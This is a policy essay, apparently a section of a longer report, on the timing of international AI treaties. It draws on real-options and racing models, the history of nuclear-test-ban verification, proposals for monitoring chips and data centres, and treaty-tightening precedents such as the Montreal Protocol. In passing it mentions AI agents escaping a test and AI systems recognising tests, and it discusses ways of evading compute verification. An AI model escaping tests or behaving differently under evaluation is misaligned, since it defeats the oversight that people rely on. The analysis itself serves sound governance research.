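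One reason is that nobody can prove a project has failed. A technology that misses its target might still reach it with another year's work, or succeed in a different market. Managers at one company spoke of a "death row" of projects that it had formally decided to end but that kept surviving. Adner and Levinthal therefore want companies to set the criteria and deadline for giving up before they begin. But a company that stops on schedule may waste discoveries it didn't expect to make. Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that critics who treated these difficulties as simple problems of implementation were ignoring this trade-off.

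The table applies the comparison to AI.

| What a share option has | Whether a plan to regulate AI by treaty later has it |
|---|---|
| A value that the holder can't influence | No. Governments that promote AI while they wait make a later treaty more costly |
| A clear signal of that value | Only in part. Experts disagree about the evidence, and companies supply much of it |
| An expiry date known in advance | No. A rival's progress may end the option at any time |
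| A holder who can act alone | No. Other governments also have to sign |

The last and most serious difference is that the holder of a call option can exercise it without the seller's permission, but no government can create a treaty alone. Rinehart's claim that regulators hold a real option is therefore more convincing for a national agency that can already recall products than for an international rule. Governments could meet more of the conditions for a real option by agreeing in advance on what evidence would bring a rule into effect.

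### How likely a late agreement has to be

Let s be the chance that governments conclude an agreement in time after learning that AI is dangerous. (Earlier, s stood for the chance of losing steering despite an early treaty. From here on it has this new meaning.) If AI isn't dangerous, the governments don't want a treaty, so s matters only in the dangerous case. Waiting is then worth

0.4 × 10 × s = 4s

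Signing now is worth 3.2, so it is better if s is below 0.8. For any probability of danger p, signing now is better when

p > 8 / (28 − 10s)

The threshold is 0.44 if a late agreement is certain and 0.35 if it has an even chance. If a late agreement is impossible, the threshold falls to 0.29, the point at which the NPV of signing turns positive. The ordinary NPV rule is then correct, because the governments can only sign now or never.

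Governments might also agree on a treaty in time, only for it to no longer work because the technical means of steering AI have been lost. If q is again the chance of this happening, waiting is worth 4s(1 − q). With q at 10 per cent, waiting is better only if s is above 0.89.

Even an s of 0.8 is hard to reach. Governments have to agree on what the evidence shows, negotiate a text, ratify it, and bring in every state whose absence would make it useless. If each of these four steps independently has a 90 per cent chance of success, s is only 0.66.

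A treaty now may be just as unlikely, as the experts who rule one out for the foreseeable future believe. Suppose an attempt now succeeds with probability a, and a failed attempt leaves the later chance as it was. Trying now is then worth

3.2a + 4s(1 − a)

This is more than 4s whenever s is below 0.8, however small a is. Poor prospects today therefore reduce the value of an attempt but do not make waiting the better choice. If a is 0.1 and s is 0.5, trying now gains 0.12, which would justify only a little diplomatic effort. The gain could disappear if a failed negotiation made the governments less willing to try again.

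### How a race lowers the chance

A firm facing uncertainty has less reason to wait when a rival could take the prize first. Economists study how uncertainty and rivalry together affect timing in models called option games. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) applies an option game to two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks.

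The state that deploys AGI first pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the winner gets a prize V, while the loser gets nothing. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

- πV − (1 − π)D − I for deploying first
- −(1 − π)D for letting the rival deploy first

A state suffers the same loss from a catastrophe whether it deploys first or comes second, so the size of that loss doesn't affect which option is better. Suppose the system is safe with probability 0.8, deploying it costs 1, the prize is worth 3 and a catastrophe causes a loss of 20. Deploying first is worth −2.6 and coming second is worth −4, so each state hurries to deploy a system that it expects to do it harm. If the loss is 40 instead, the payoffs are −6.6 and −8, and going first is still better by 1.4. Tan calls the range of cases in which this happens the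 "suicide region".

But the comparison assumes that if one state holds back, the other will deploy. If neither deploys, both get zero, which is better than −2.6. A state that expected its rival to hold back would therefore do the same, and the worse the catastrophe, the more it would lose by deploying. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, and leaves the value of waiting itself to later research. The numbers support a narrower conclusion, that a race can continue even when both sides would prefer to stop. Whether s is high or low then depends largely on what each state expects of the other.

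Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine those expectations in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two firms developing a dangerous technology until each stops for good. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop no later than when the hazard of disaster equals the rate at which a firm could raise its profits by continuing alone. If each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, a firm that stops can't count on its rival following in time, and both may race until disaster. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither gains by departing alone) ends in disaster. When the firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can even do harm, because it tempts each firm to let the other stop first.

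In a later model, firms can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady pace. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, that racing and pacing are both possible when it is intermediate, and that only pacing survives when it is high. Unlike in Tan's model, a greater danger can therefore bring restraint. Firms that keep to the pace of safety research avoid the hazard but give up some growth in profits. With a constant hazard, both do better by pacing than by racing if

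hazard > (1 − g) × growth in profits at full speed

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If racing raises profits by 20 per cent a year and g is one half, pacing pays when the hazard is above 10 per cent a year. For pacing to last, neither firm must gain by going ahead alone. That gain is larger if a firm can hide its progress, because it can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

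Both papers are about firms, though Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Both papers also assume that the two sides know how large the hazard is. If one government put it at 1 per cent a year and the other at 20, only the second would see a reason to slow down. Shared evidence could therefore raise s, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate even on safety research.

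Delay may also make an agreement harder to maintain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. This source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after two years the follower could catch up in only 5.7 months by secretly breaking the agreement. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on the burden of deterring a breakout exceeds what the countries gain from the agreement.

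In the same scenario, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is already below the limit. If the rivals became more alike while they put off a treaty, the treaty might therefore fail from the first day unless monitoring became cheaper. Gan's figures are illustrative, however. As a counterexample, the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their strategic missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. A leading state may be more willing to negotiate once it has a smaller lead to protect.

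### Agreeing before anyone knows who gains

Learning can make agreement harder. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, show that countries may form a treaty more easily before they know how much each will benefit from it. In their model, three countries have the same costs of cutting pollution. All three benefit from the total cut, but by different amounts, and at first none knows how much it will benefit. Each country decides whether to join the treaty. Members then choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while an outsider chooses what is best for itself.

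Suppose that each unit cut by anyone is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third, and that a country pays y²/2 to cut y units. Before they know their positions, each expects a benefit of 2 per unit. If all three join, each cuts 6 units and expects

2 × 18 − 18 = 18

A country that stays out cuts 2 units while the others cut 4 each, and it expects 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, the same as if it joined. It gains nothing by staying out, so the full treaty can form, though only just.

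Once the three countries know their positions, the one with the smallest benefit stays out of the treaty, because it would get zero inside and 10.5 outside. The other two then also fail to agree, because the middle country would get 9.5 in a treaty of two and 10 with no treaty.

| When countries learn who benefits most | Side payments | Who joins | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| After joining and setting the cuts | No | All three | 54 |
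| After joining but before setting the cuts | No | All three | 54 |
| Before joining | No | Nobody | 29 |
| Before joining | Yes | All three | 54 |

The figures are illustrative and use payoffs of the kind analysed by Finus and Pintassilgo (2010). Their working paper, also titled *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, sets out when the result holds. Charles Kolstad and Alistair Ulph reached a similar conclusion in 2008 with simpler payoffs. They also considered countries that join before they learn but set their cuts afterwards. With more than three countries, however, a full treaty may not form even if nobody knows who will gain.

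Side payments can reverse the result. The three countries would need 10.5, 18 and 22.5 to stay in the treaty, 51 in total, and it produces 54. The country that gains most can therefore pay the one that gains least and still come out ahead. Finus and Pintassilgo find that differences between countries can even become an advantage when side payments are possible. The economist Toshiyuki Fujita, who extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries, found that negotiating before or after learning made little difference, and attributed this to side payments.

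What the countries learn also matters. Suppose each unit cut is worth either 1 to all three or 3 to all three, with equal chances. Learning which value is correct gives no country a special reason to leave and lets the members match their cuts to the benefit, so each country's expected payoff rises from 18 to 22.5.

While governments wait on AI, they may learn whether it threatens everyone and who is winning the race. Learning of a common danger should make agreement easier, but learning that one country is pulling ahead should make it harder. Governments could reduce the second effect by promising the loser a share of the benefits. In Tan's model, if each side's loss from a catastrophe is set at 20, the loser of the race would have to receive about 44 per cent of the prize for competing states to hold back as long as a planner acting for both would want. The leading state would have to promise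 this share before it had won, and the other state would have to believe the promise.

The case for agreeing early also depends on members staying once they know how much they stand to gain. In the pollution example, the country with the least to gain would improve its payoff by 10.5 if it could leave at that point. A right to leave makes signing early less risky for each government, but it also weakens the advantage of signing before anyone knows who will gain.

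AI treaties also differ from the pollution treaties in Na and Shin's model, in which countries can't affect how bad the problem turns out to be. The risk from AI depends partly on what governments allow developers to build. Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel (2014), in *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty*, found that participation may rise when the uncertainty depends on countries' own conduct, and that full cooperation is possible in their model only in that case.

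### Agreement after a crisis

People who would rather wait can answer that today's politics is a poor guide to s, the chance of agreement once governments have learned that AI is dangerous. Learning this, perhaps from a serious accident, could change what they are willing to sign. In the later model by Fudenberg and Koh, an accident that convinced both sides of a high hazard could move them from a situation in which only racing lasts to one in which restraint lasts.

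Tan expects "warning shots", or limited disasters, to fail to slow the race unless they lead governments to change the rewards for going first, because a higher estimate of D, the loss from a catastrophe, leaves the advantage of going first unchanged. They could even speed up the race if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state believes its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Going first then seems to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 2 if D is 20 and 4 if an accident raises the estimate to 40.

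The response to Chernobyl gives some support to both views. States quickly concluded treaties on early notification and emergency assistance. But the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which obliges states to regulate the safety of their nuclear power stations, followed only in 1994 and entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after the accident. It relies on states reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties. A crisis may therefore raise s a great deal for a duty to report accidents but much less for a rule that restricts what states build. Chernobyl was also an easier case than an AI race, since no government had to give up a lead over a rival to sign.

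### What happened in 2026

Leaders of AI companies describe a coordination problem of the kind Fudenberg and Koh model. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for pacing. Such statements are easy to make, but they suggest that this is not a race in which nobody would stop even if everyone else did.

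Governments have done less. Since the attack on Hugging Face, the United States and China have reached their unwritten understanding on military AI, but they still have no working channel for AI incidents. The attack probably did not prompt the understanding, which covers weapons rather than AI agents that escape a test.

This record gives little reason to put s as high as 0.8 for a treaty that caps training. But the record is weak evidence, because the attack was a limited warning and neither government has concluded that AI is dangerous enough to need such a treaty. s is probably higher for a duty to report incidents, since both governments already plan a channel and neither would have to slow its own developers to use it.

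## Building verification before there is a treaty

Governments that can't yet agree on a treaty can still start building ways to check that states comply with one. This verification takes time to develop, so states that start only after they learn that AI is dangerous may have to sign a treaty that nobody can enforce. Building verification early is like buying an option, because it takes resources now and makes a later limit enforceable.

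### What the option is worth

The treaty example has so far assumed that every government obeys. Suppose instead that some would cheat if nobody could check, so that an unverified treaty is worth only 5 a period when AI is dangerous, instead of 10. The numbers are still illustrative. For governments that wait and learn the truth, waiting is worth

- 0.4 × 10 = 4.0 with verification
- 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 without it

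They should therefore pay up to 2.0 to have verification ready by the second period. With probability 0.6, AI turns out not to be dangerous, they sign nothing, and they never use the system. The money then looks wasted, but they couldn't have known that when they spent it.

Verification is worth up to 5p, where p is the probability that AI is dangerous, so it is worth up to 0.5 even to a government that puts p at only 0.1. Governments that sign at once gain the same 2.0 in the base case, because the verification system makes the treaty fully effective in the second period if AI is dangerous. Governments that disagree about when to sign can agree on this spending, as they can on the preparation against loss of steering.

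The system is worth less if it might not be ready, or if governments might fail to agree even after learning of the danger. If each of these failures has a 50 per cent chance, the system's value falls to 0.5. But verification may also make agreement more likely. A system that is sure to be ready is worth 1.0 if the chance of a late agreement stays at 50 per cent, and 1.8 if the system raises that chance to 70 per cent.

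### How seismologists prepared the nuclear test ban

Governments prepared verification in this way for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. Underground tests were the hardest to verify. In September 1957, the United States carried out the first underground test that released no radioactive material, so it could be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no station more than 400 kilometres away had detected the waves, then changed the distance to 3,700 kilometres after scientists protested (Console, 2025).

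Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in July 1958 and considered a network of 160 to 170 land stations to detect nuclear tests. The stations could distinguish 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion from nuclear tests. Inspectors would have to check the rest, which the Soviet side put at 20 a year and the American side at 100. Governments never built the network. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

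Experts went on meeting occasionally until 1973, when two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that such meetings would never produce a working system and that a permanent group with a political mandate was needed. On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which first met eleven days later. The group, which included both Americans and Soviets, was to specify a monitoring system, while governments would make any decision about a treaty.

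The group planned a network of seismic stations, links between them, and centres to analyse the data. Each station would routinely send a short summary of every signal, and a full recording only if someone asked about a particular event. At first the stations sent their summaries by telex over the weather services' network. The group then ran three global tests, mainly on natural earthquakes:

- In 1984, stations exchanged summaries.
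- In 1991, they also exchanged full recordings over faster links. Analysts worked at up to four trial data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia.
- From January 1995 to February 2000, a single prototype centre in Arlington collected data from more than 200 facilities, which by then included other kinds of sensor. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre's bulletins listed 99,212 events.

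Negotiations on the treaty lasted from 1994 to 1996. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the negotiators drew heavily on the group's results. All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic institute that helped to design the treaty's monitoring system, so they may overrate its influence. But the link between the preparation and the monitoring system is well documented. The treaty's data centre in Vienna took over the prototype's software, and many of the scientists went on to work for the new organisation.

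### What the early work could not do

The monitoring system works. By late 2021, 303 of its 337 planned facilities had been certified. Floyd (2026), who heads the organisation that runs the system, writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that it can detect an explosion equal to 500 tons of TNT, about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it has detected every test North Korea declared.

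The treaty is still not in force. Gungor's *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (2026) reported that 179 states had ratified it by August 2026. But it needs ratification by 44 particular states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Experts from India and Pakistan took part in the group's early sessions, yet neither country has signed.

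Monitoring without a treaty in force leaves some disputes unresolved. In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests, which both deny. States can't demand an on-site inspection until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force. Even then, the treaty's organisation would supply data, and each state would decide for itself whether another had broken the rules.

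Better seismology alone did not produce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. By the late 1960s, scientists could monitor underground tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, but governments took almost thirty more years to adopt a complete ban. The work on monitoring became useful when the Cold War ended and governments were willing to negotiate. The fall in testing, from more than 2,000 explosions before 1996 to fewer than a dozen since, was not due only to the treaty, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992.

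AI development is harder to verify than nuclear testing in two ways. Seismic waves cross borders, so the monitoring network could detect North Korea's nuclear tests without the country's consent, whereas a training run inside a data centre sends no such signal abroad. The computing power needed for a dangerous AI model also keeps falling, while the size of a one-kiloton explosion stays the same.

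### The components proposed for AI

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying AI agreements (a GPU is the type of chip that trains most AI models). Most of them would monitor chips, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Verifiers would have to make sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden, that new chips come under monitoring, and that nobody hides a large stock.

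| Component | What it shows | Readiness | Time needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each AI chip and where it is | Feasible for new chips | Short for new chips, longer for those already sold | Record-keeping by makers and owners |
| Data-centre declarations | Where the large sites are | Satellites can confirm large sites | Short, once states agree | Searching for undeclared sites |
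| Inspections | How many chips a site has and whether anyone has tampered with them | Usable now | Almost none, once states grant access | Trained staff and exposure of secrets |
| Hardware features | What the chips are doing | Mostly without working prototypes | A few years of serious effort | Tens of millions of dollars for a test cluster, then equipment at every site |
| Personnel reporting | Secret projects and forbidden research | Some whistleblower laws exist | The time needed to pass laws | Little money, but some privacy |

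The times and costs for registries, declarations and personnel reporting are judgements, since the verification studies concentrate on technical feasibility.

**Chip registries** are feasible because so few companies make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, three firms supply the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Chips already sold are harder to register. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, but about a million might remain unaccounted for. Every month without a registry adds chips that inspectors would later have to find, which is a reason to start the registry before other parts of verification.

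**Data-centre declarations** are useful only if other states can notice what a government leaves out. Satellite images reliably reveal sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. That 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

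Whether this is good enough depends on the cap. Proposed caps on training runs range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would need eight years to reach the highest cap, a month to reach 10²⁵, and three days to reach the lowest. Satellites could therefore help verify a high cap, but a low one would require other ways of finding hidden chips.

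**Inspections** are the most mature component. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as deployable today, though they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes. Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing, however. There is precedent for inspections on the scale required. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, although that was probably too low even then.

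Several technologies could help verify compliance with a treaty. A meter in a data centre could record how much power the chips draw, which gives clues to the kind of work they are doing. Secure parts built into the chips could confirm facts about their use. Verifiers could also rerun a small sample of a site's computations to check that the owner declared them honestly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warned in 2026 that none of these technologies is mature and that barely 50 people work on them worldwide. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), where they say they think verification for AI in data centres is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It would require new hardware at each site and a data centre that both sides trust to run the checks. They expect detailed rules for mobile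 devices, such as AI-enabled weapons, to face much greater political obstacles.

**Personnel reporting** is a way to detect secret AI projects through the people who work on them instead of the chips they use. Five of the eight sets of proposals include protection for whistleblowers, but only two would monitor where AI researchers work. A large secret project needs many skilled people, and one of them might report it. A report is less likely if the project is small or the country punishes people who speak out.

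Combining verification components helps most when they don't share the same weakness. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) groups its methods into six layers that rest on different assumptions. Extra layers with the same weakness would add little, just as repeating tests adds little if a dangerous AI system can recognise them.

Verification also faces obstacles that aren't technical. Koopmanschap and Barten don't cover the legal and commercial ones, or what governments would do after catching a violation. States that can detect cheating but won't respond to it are unlikely to deter it.

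### Why the hardware needs an early start

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out that some steps in developing verification have to happen in sequence. Engineers can't test a device before someone has designed it, or install it everywhere before they have tested it. More money after a catastrophe would therefore shorten the wait for verification but not eliminate it.

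IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and charitable funders to speed up the work. It would set target dates for each technology, pay for test equipment, and build a pilot data centre whose use outsiders can verify. It would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements about small computing clusters and win prizes for breaking an agreement unnoticed or proving that another team has broken one. This kind of test would be especially valuable because AI verification has to work against people who try to evade it, whereas the seismologists tested their network mainly on earthquakes.

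If verification technology isn't ready, governments can still enforce a crude limit. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. IFP fears that attempts to pace AI development would turn into a pause for this reason.

Better verification could therefore reduce the loss from an unnecessary treaty as well as make a needed one effective. In the original treaty example, that loss is 4 a period, and signing now would be better than waiting if it were less than 3.3. Verification that was already in place, and that let harmless work continue, might bring the loss below that level, in which case governments that had built it in order to wait might no longer need to.

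### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock apply the idea of an option to government as a whole. The strategy they call "radical optionality" is to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending generously on the capacity to regulate later. It rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will bring a change as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
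2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how society should respond.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock don't argue for the first assumption, which others have debated at length. The fourth assumption makes the strategy urgent. The history of the test ban supports that assumption, since the third seismic test alone took five years.

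Most of their measures are domestic. They want companies to publish their safety policies and report more sensitive information to governments, and outside auditors to check both. They would protect employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken, expand government testing of models, and help companies guard model weights against theft. They also want governments to pay enough to hire experts, and perhaps to keep a reserve corps to call on in an emergency. They argue that the US Congress should not override state AI laws until it has decided what should replace them.

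These measures would not verify a treaty, but a government without them would struggle to take part in one. For example, it can't declare its largest training runs to other states if companies don't report those runs to it.

Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend almost any amount of money on verification, because even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost many times over. But almost any programme would pass that test, just as it would pass a break-even analysis of a £100 trillion disaster, so the argument doesn't help a government choose between hiring testers and building a pilot data centre. Actual requests are far more modest. IFP, for example, asks for at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI testing centre.

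They oppose a treaty banning development of the most advanced AI. Apart from its poor political prospects, they consider it bad policy because rules are hard to change once adopted, AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic, and authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research if democracies restricted their own.

The point about authoritarian states is a good objection to democracies stopping alone, but a weaker one to a treaty that includes China and that each side can check. Verification would therefore answer part of Winter and Bullock's case against a ban, but not their other reasons. They also argue that people who want a ban should support their measures in the meantime, since those measures are much more likely to become law.

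### The risks of building it

Verification could do harm even if the technology works. An organisation set up to monitor AI may, like other regulatory bodies, resist being closed, and governments that can enforce a limit may be too quick to impose one. Winter and Bullock raise the concern about hasty limits and respond that elected bodies should oversee the regulators, and that most of the measures they propose give officials information rather than new powers.

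In the treaty example, a mistaken treaty causes a loss of 4 in the second period, and the probability that AI is not dangerous is 0.6. If verification raises the chance of a treaty in that case by x, the expected loss is 2.4x. When verification is worth the full 2.0, x would have to reach 83 per cent to cancel the gain. When it is worth only 0.5, because agreement and readiness are both uncertain, 21 per cent is enough. The objection is therefore strongest when governments are unlikely to reach a useful treaty.

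Some components of a verification system carry a greater risk of surveillance than others. A registry shows who owns chips, and a power meter shows roughly how a site uses them. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses automatically screening all user queries and AI responses to detect forbidden research. A government could use the same system to watch its critics. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the potential for abuse. Verifying a cap on large training runs requires much less information about individuals than verifying a ban on certain research, so governments can limit the danger by choosing rules they can check without reading people's conversations.

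Inspections could also expose trade secrets or military work. Engineers hope to prevent this with devices that report only whether a site complies, or with an AI inspector that examines sensitive data, gives a short answer and then has its memory wiped. But these methods are among the least developed. Human inspection is the most developed method, but it also requires the most access. Governments that need to verify a treaty soon would therefore have to accept more exposure than those that can wait for better technology.

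Governments may also build verification around the wrong thing. If dangerous models come to need only a few hundred chips, a system designed to monitor large data centres will miss them. Winter and Bullock recommend letting an agency update outdated thresholds, but that would not help if the monitoring equipment were in the wrong places. Investment in people and testing methods carries less of this risk because governments can redirect it more easily.

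Verification systems may be useful even without a treaty, which would recover part of their cost if AI turned out not to need one. The test-ban network supplied data on the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and the earthquake that led to the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. IFP suggests that AI companies could use verification to show one another that they had not trained models on dangerous virology data.

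Governments might also use verification work as an excuse to avoid setting any limits. The seismologists met for more than 17 years before treaty negotiations began, and states carried out hundreds of nuclear tests in that time. There is little evidence that the group caused the delay, since governments had failed to agree on a complete ban for almost two decades before it existed. In the treaty example, if s is the chance of a late agreement, waiting is worth 4s with verification and 2s without. If we ignore its cost, verification work would therefore have to cut the chance of agreement by more than half before it did more harm than good. But governments already have inspectors and satellites that could check compliance with a high cap on training, so unfinished hardware is a poor reason to delay such a cap.

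## Agreements that tighten when agreed warning signs appear

Governments that aren't ready to apply a cap on AI could agree now on one that takes effect only when certain warning signs appear. They would do most of the diplomatic work early, without restricting systems that might prove harmless. Such an agreement needs signposts, which are the indicators to monitor, and triggers, which are the values of those indicators at which the obligations change. Water engineers have a well-developed method for choosing both, because they must decide when to raise flood walls without knowing how fast the sea will rise.

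### How an adaptive pathway works

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, set out the method in eight steps. Its core is a sequence of five tasks:

1. List the actions that could achieve the goal.
2. Find the conditions under which each action stops working, and estimate when they will arrive. This is the action's "sell-by date".
3. Map the possible switches from each action to the next.
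4. Choose signposts that show whether those conditions are approaching.
5. Set triggers early enough to leave time to prepare the next action.

The sell-by date only has to be roughly right. It might be 50 years away on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest, depending on the climate and the economy.

The map of switches between actions looks like a metro map. In an invented example, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and planners can then choose among four actions. A and D work for the rest of the century in every scenario, while B works for about five years. C also lasts the century except in one scenario, in which planners would have to switch to A, B or D. If C were much cheaper than A, they might reasonably start with it, as long as they could still switch.

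Some early actions make later ones impossible. The Netherlands stores fresh water in a large lake, the IJsselmeer, and drains the surplus into the sea. As the sea rises, engineers could let the lake rise with it or install very large pumps and keep the lake at its present level. If they choose the pumps, they can no longer store more water by raising the lake. Planners therefore have to specify which actions to take now, which to keep possible, and which to postpone.

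Haasnoot and colleagues tested the method only on a simplified version of the Dutch problem. They also accept an older warning that short-term results cannot prove that a planning method works.

### The Thames Estuary

*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* describes a similar procedure used by London's flood planners. For each indicator, such as sea level, they identify a threshold, the works that reaching it would require, and the time needed to plan and build those works.

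The Thames Barrier closes to keep storm tides out of London. According to Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, the barrier must not close more than 50 times a year on average, because engineers need time to maintain it. Higher river walls would let it stay open on more high tides. A new model of future closures led planners to bring forward the first deadline for raising those walls from 2065 to 2050.

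The deadline changed while the required height of the walls stayed the same. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* treats each deadline as a forecast of when the water will make higher walls necessary. For the defences downstream of the barrier, engineers calculate the water level at Southend, at the mouth of the estuary, that has a 0.1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year. Once that level passes 5.24 metres above the national reference point, the defences have to be 0.3 or 0.6 metres higher, depending on the place, according to *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021).

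A major change to the defences is the largest decision and has the longest lead time, an estimated 20 to 30 years according to GIZ's *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024). The Environment Agency expects the existing barrier to stop giving enough protection by 2070, so it must choose what comes next by 2040. It has seven options, and the balance of costs and benefits is very similar for four of them, which is a good reason to wait. But until the agency chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option.

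*Taking an adaptive approach* describes how the Environment Agency reviews its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. That is fast enough for tracking the sea, but it may be too slow for an AI agreement, which would have to monitor companies and states that might compete with one another and hide what they are doing.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightened

The best international precedent is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer. It mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in refrigerators and spray cans. After the signing, new data showed worse damage than expected, and governments tightened the limits twice in five years. The table gives the main limits for developed countries, from the treaty texts and the US Environmental Protection Agency's *International Treaties and Cooperation about the Protection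 of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*.

| CFC use allowed, as a share of the 1986 level | Agreed in 1987 | Agreed in 1990 | Agreed in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | By 1994 | | |
| 50% | By 1998 | From 1995 | |
| 25% | | | From 1994 |
| 15% | | From 1997 | |
| None | No date | From 2000 | From 1996 |

Three features of the treaty made this possible. The first is regular assessment. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires its parties to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each review.

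The second is a way to tighten limits without a new treaty. On the basis of an assessment, the parties can "adjust" the limits on gases the treaty already covers. They must try to reach consensus, but under the present text a two-thirds majority can decide if it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after they receive official notice. The first adjustments, UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990), also set a review for 1992 with the stated aim of speeding up the cuts. (UNEP is the UN's environment programme.)

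The third is a default that favours tightening. In the original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the 50 per cent cut would take effect unless a two-thirds majority, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise, so governments that opposed the cut would have needed a coalition to stop it. The final text made the cut harder to cancel than an earlier UNEP negotiating draft, which would have let countries with half of global consumption stop it.

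Governments still had to vote to tighten the Montreal Protocol's limits, because no measurement of the ozone layer changed them automatically. But the record supports the view that states will accept stricter limits quickly if the treaty already contains the procedure for doing so. States agreed the London adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). An amendment from the same meeting needed ratification and entered into force only in 1992, as UNEP's timeline shows.

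Adjustments can't add a new gas. That takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Governments needed amendments because industry replaced CFCs with other gases that also turned out to be harmful. Developing countries got an extra ten years for the main gases and a fund to pay their additional costs, without which China and India were unlikely to join.

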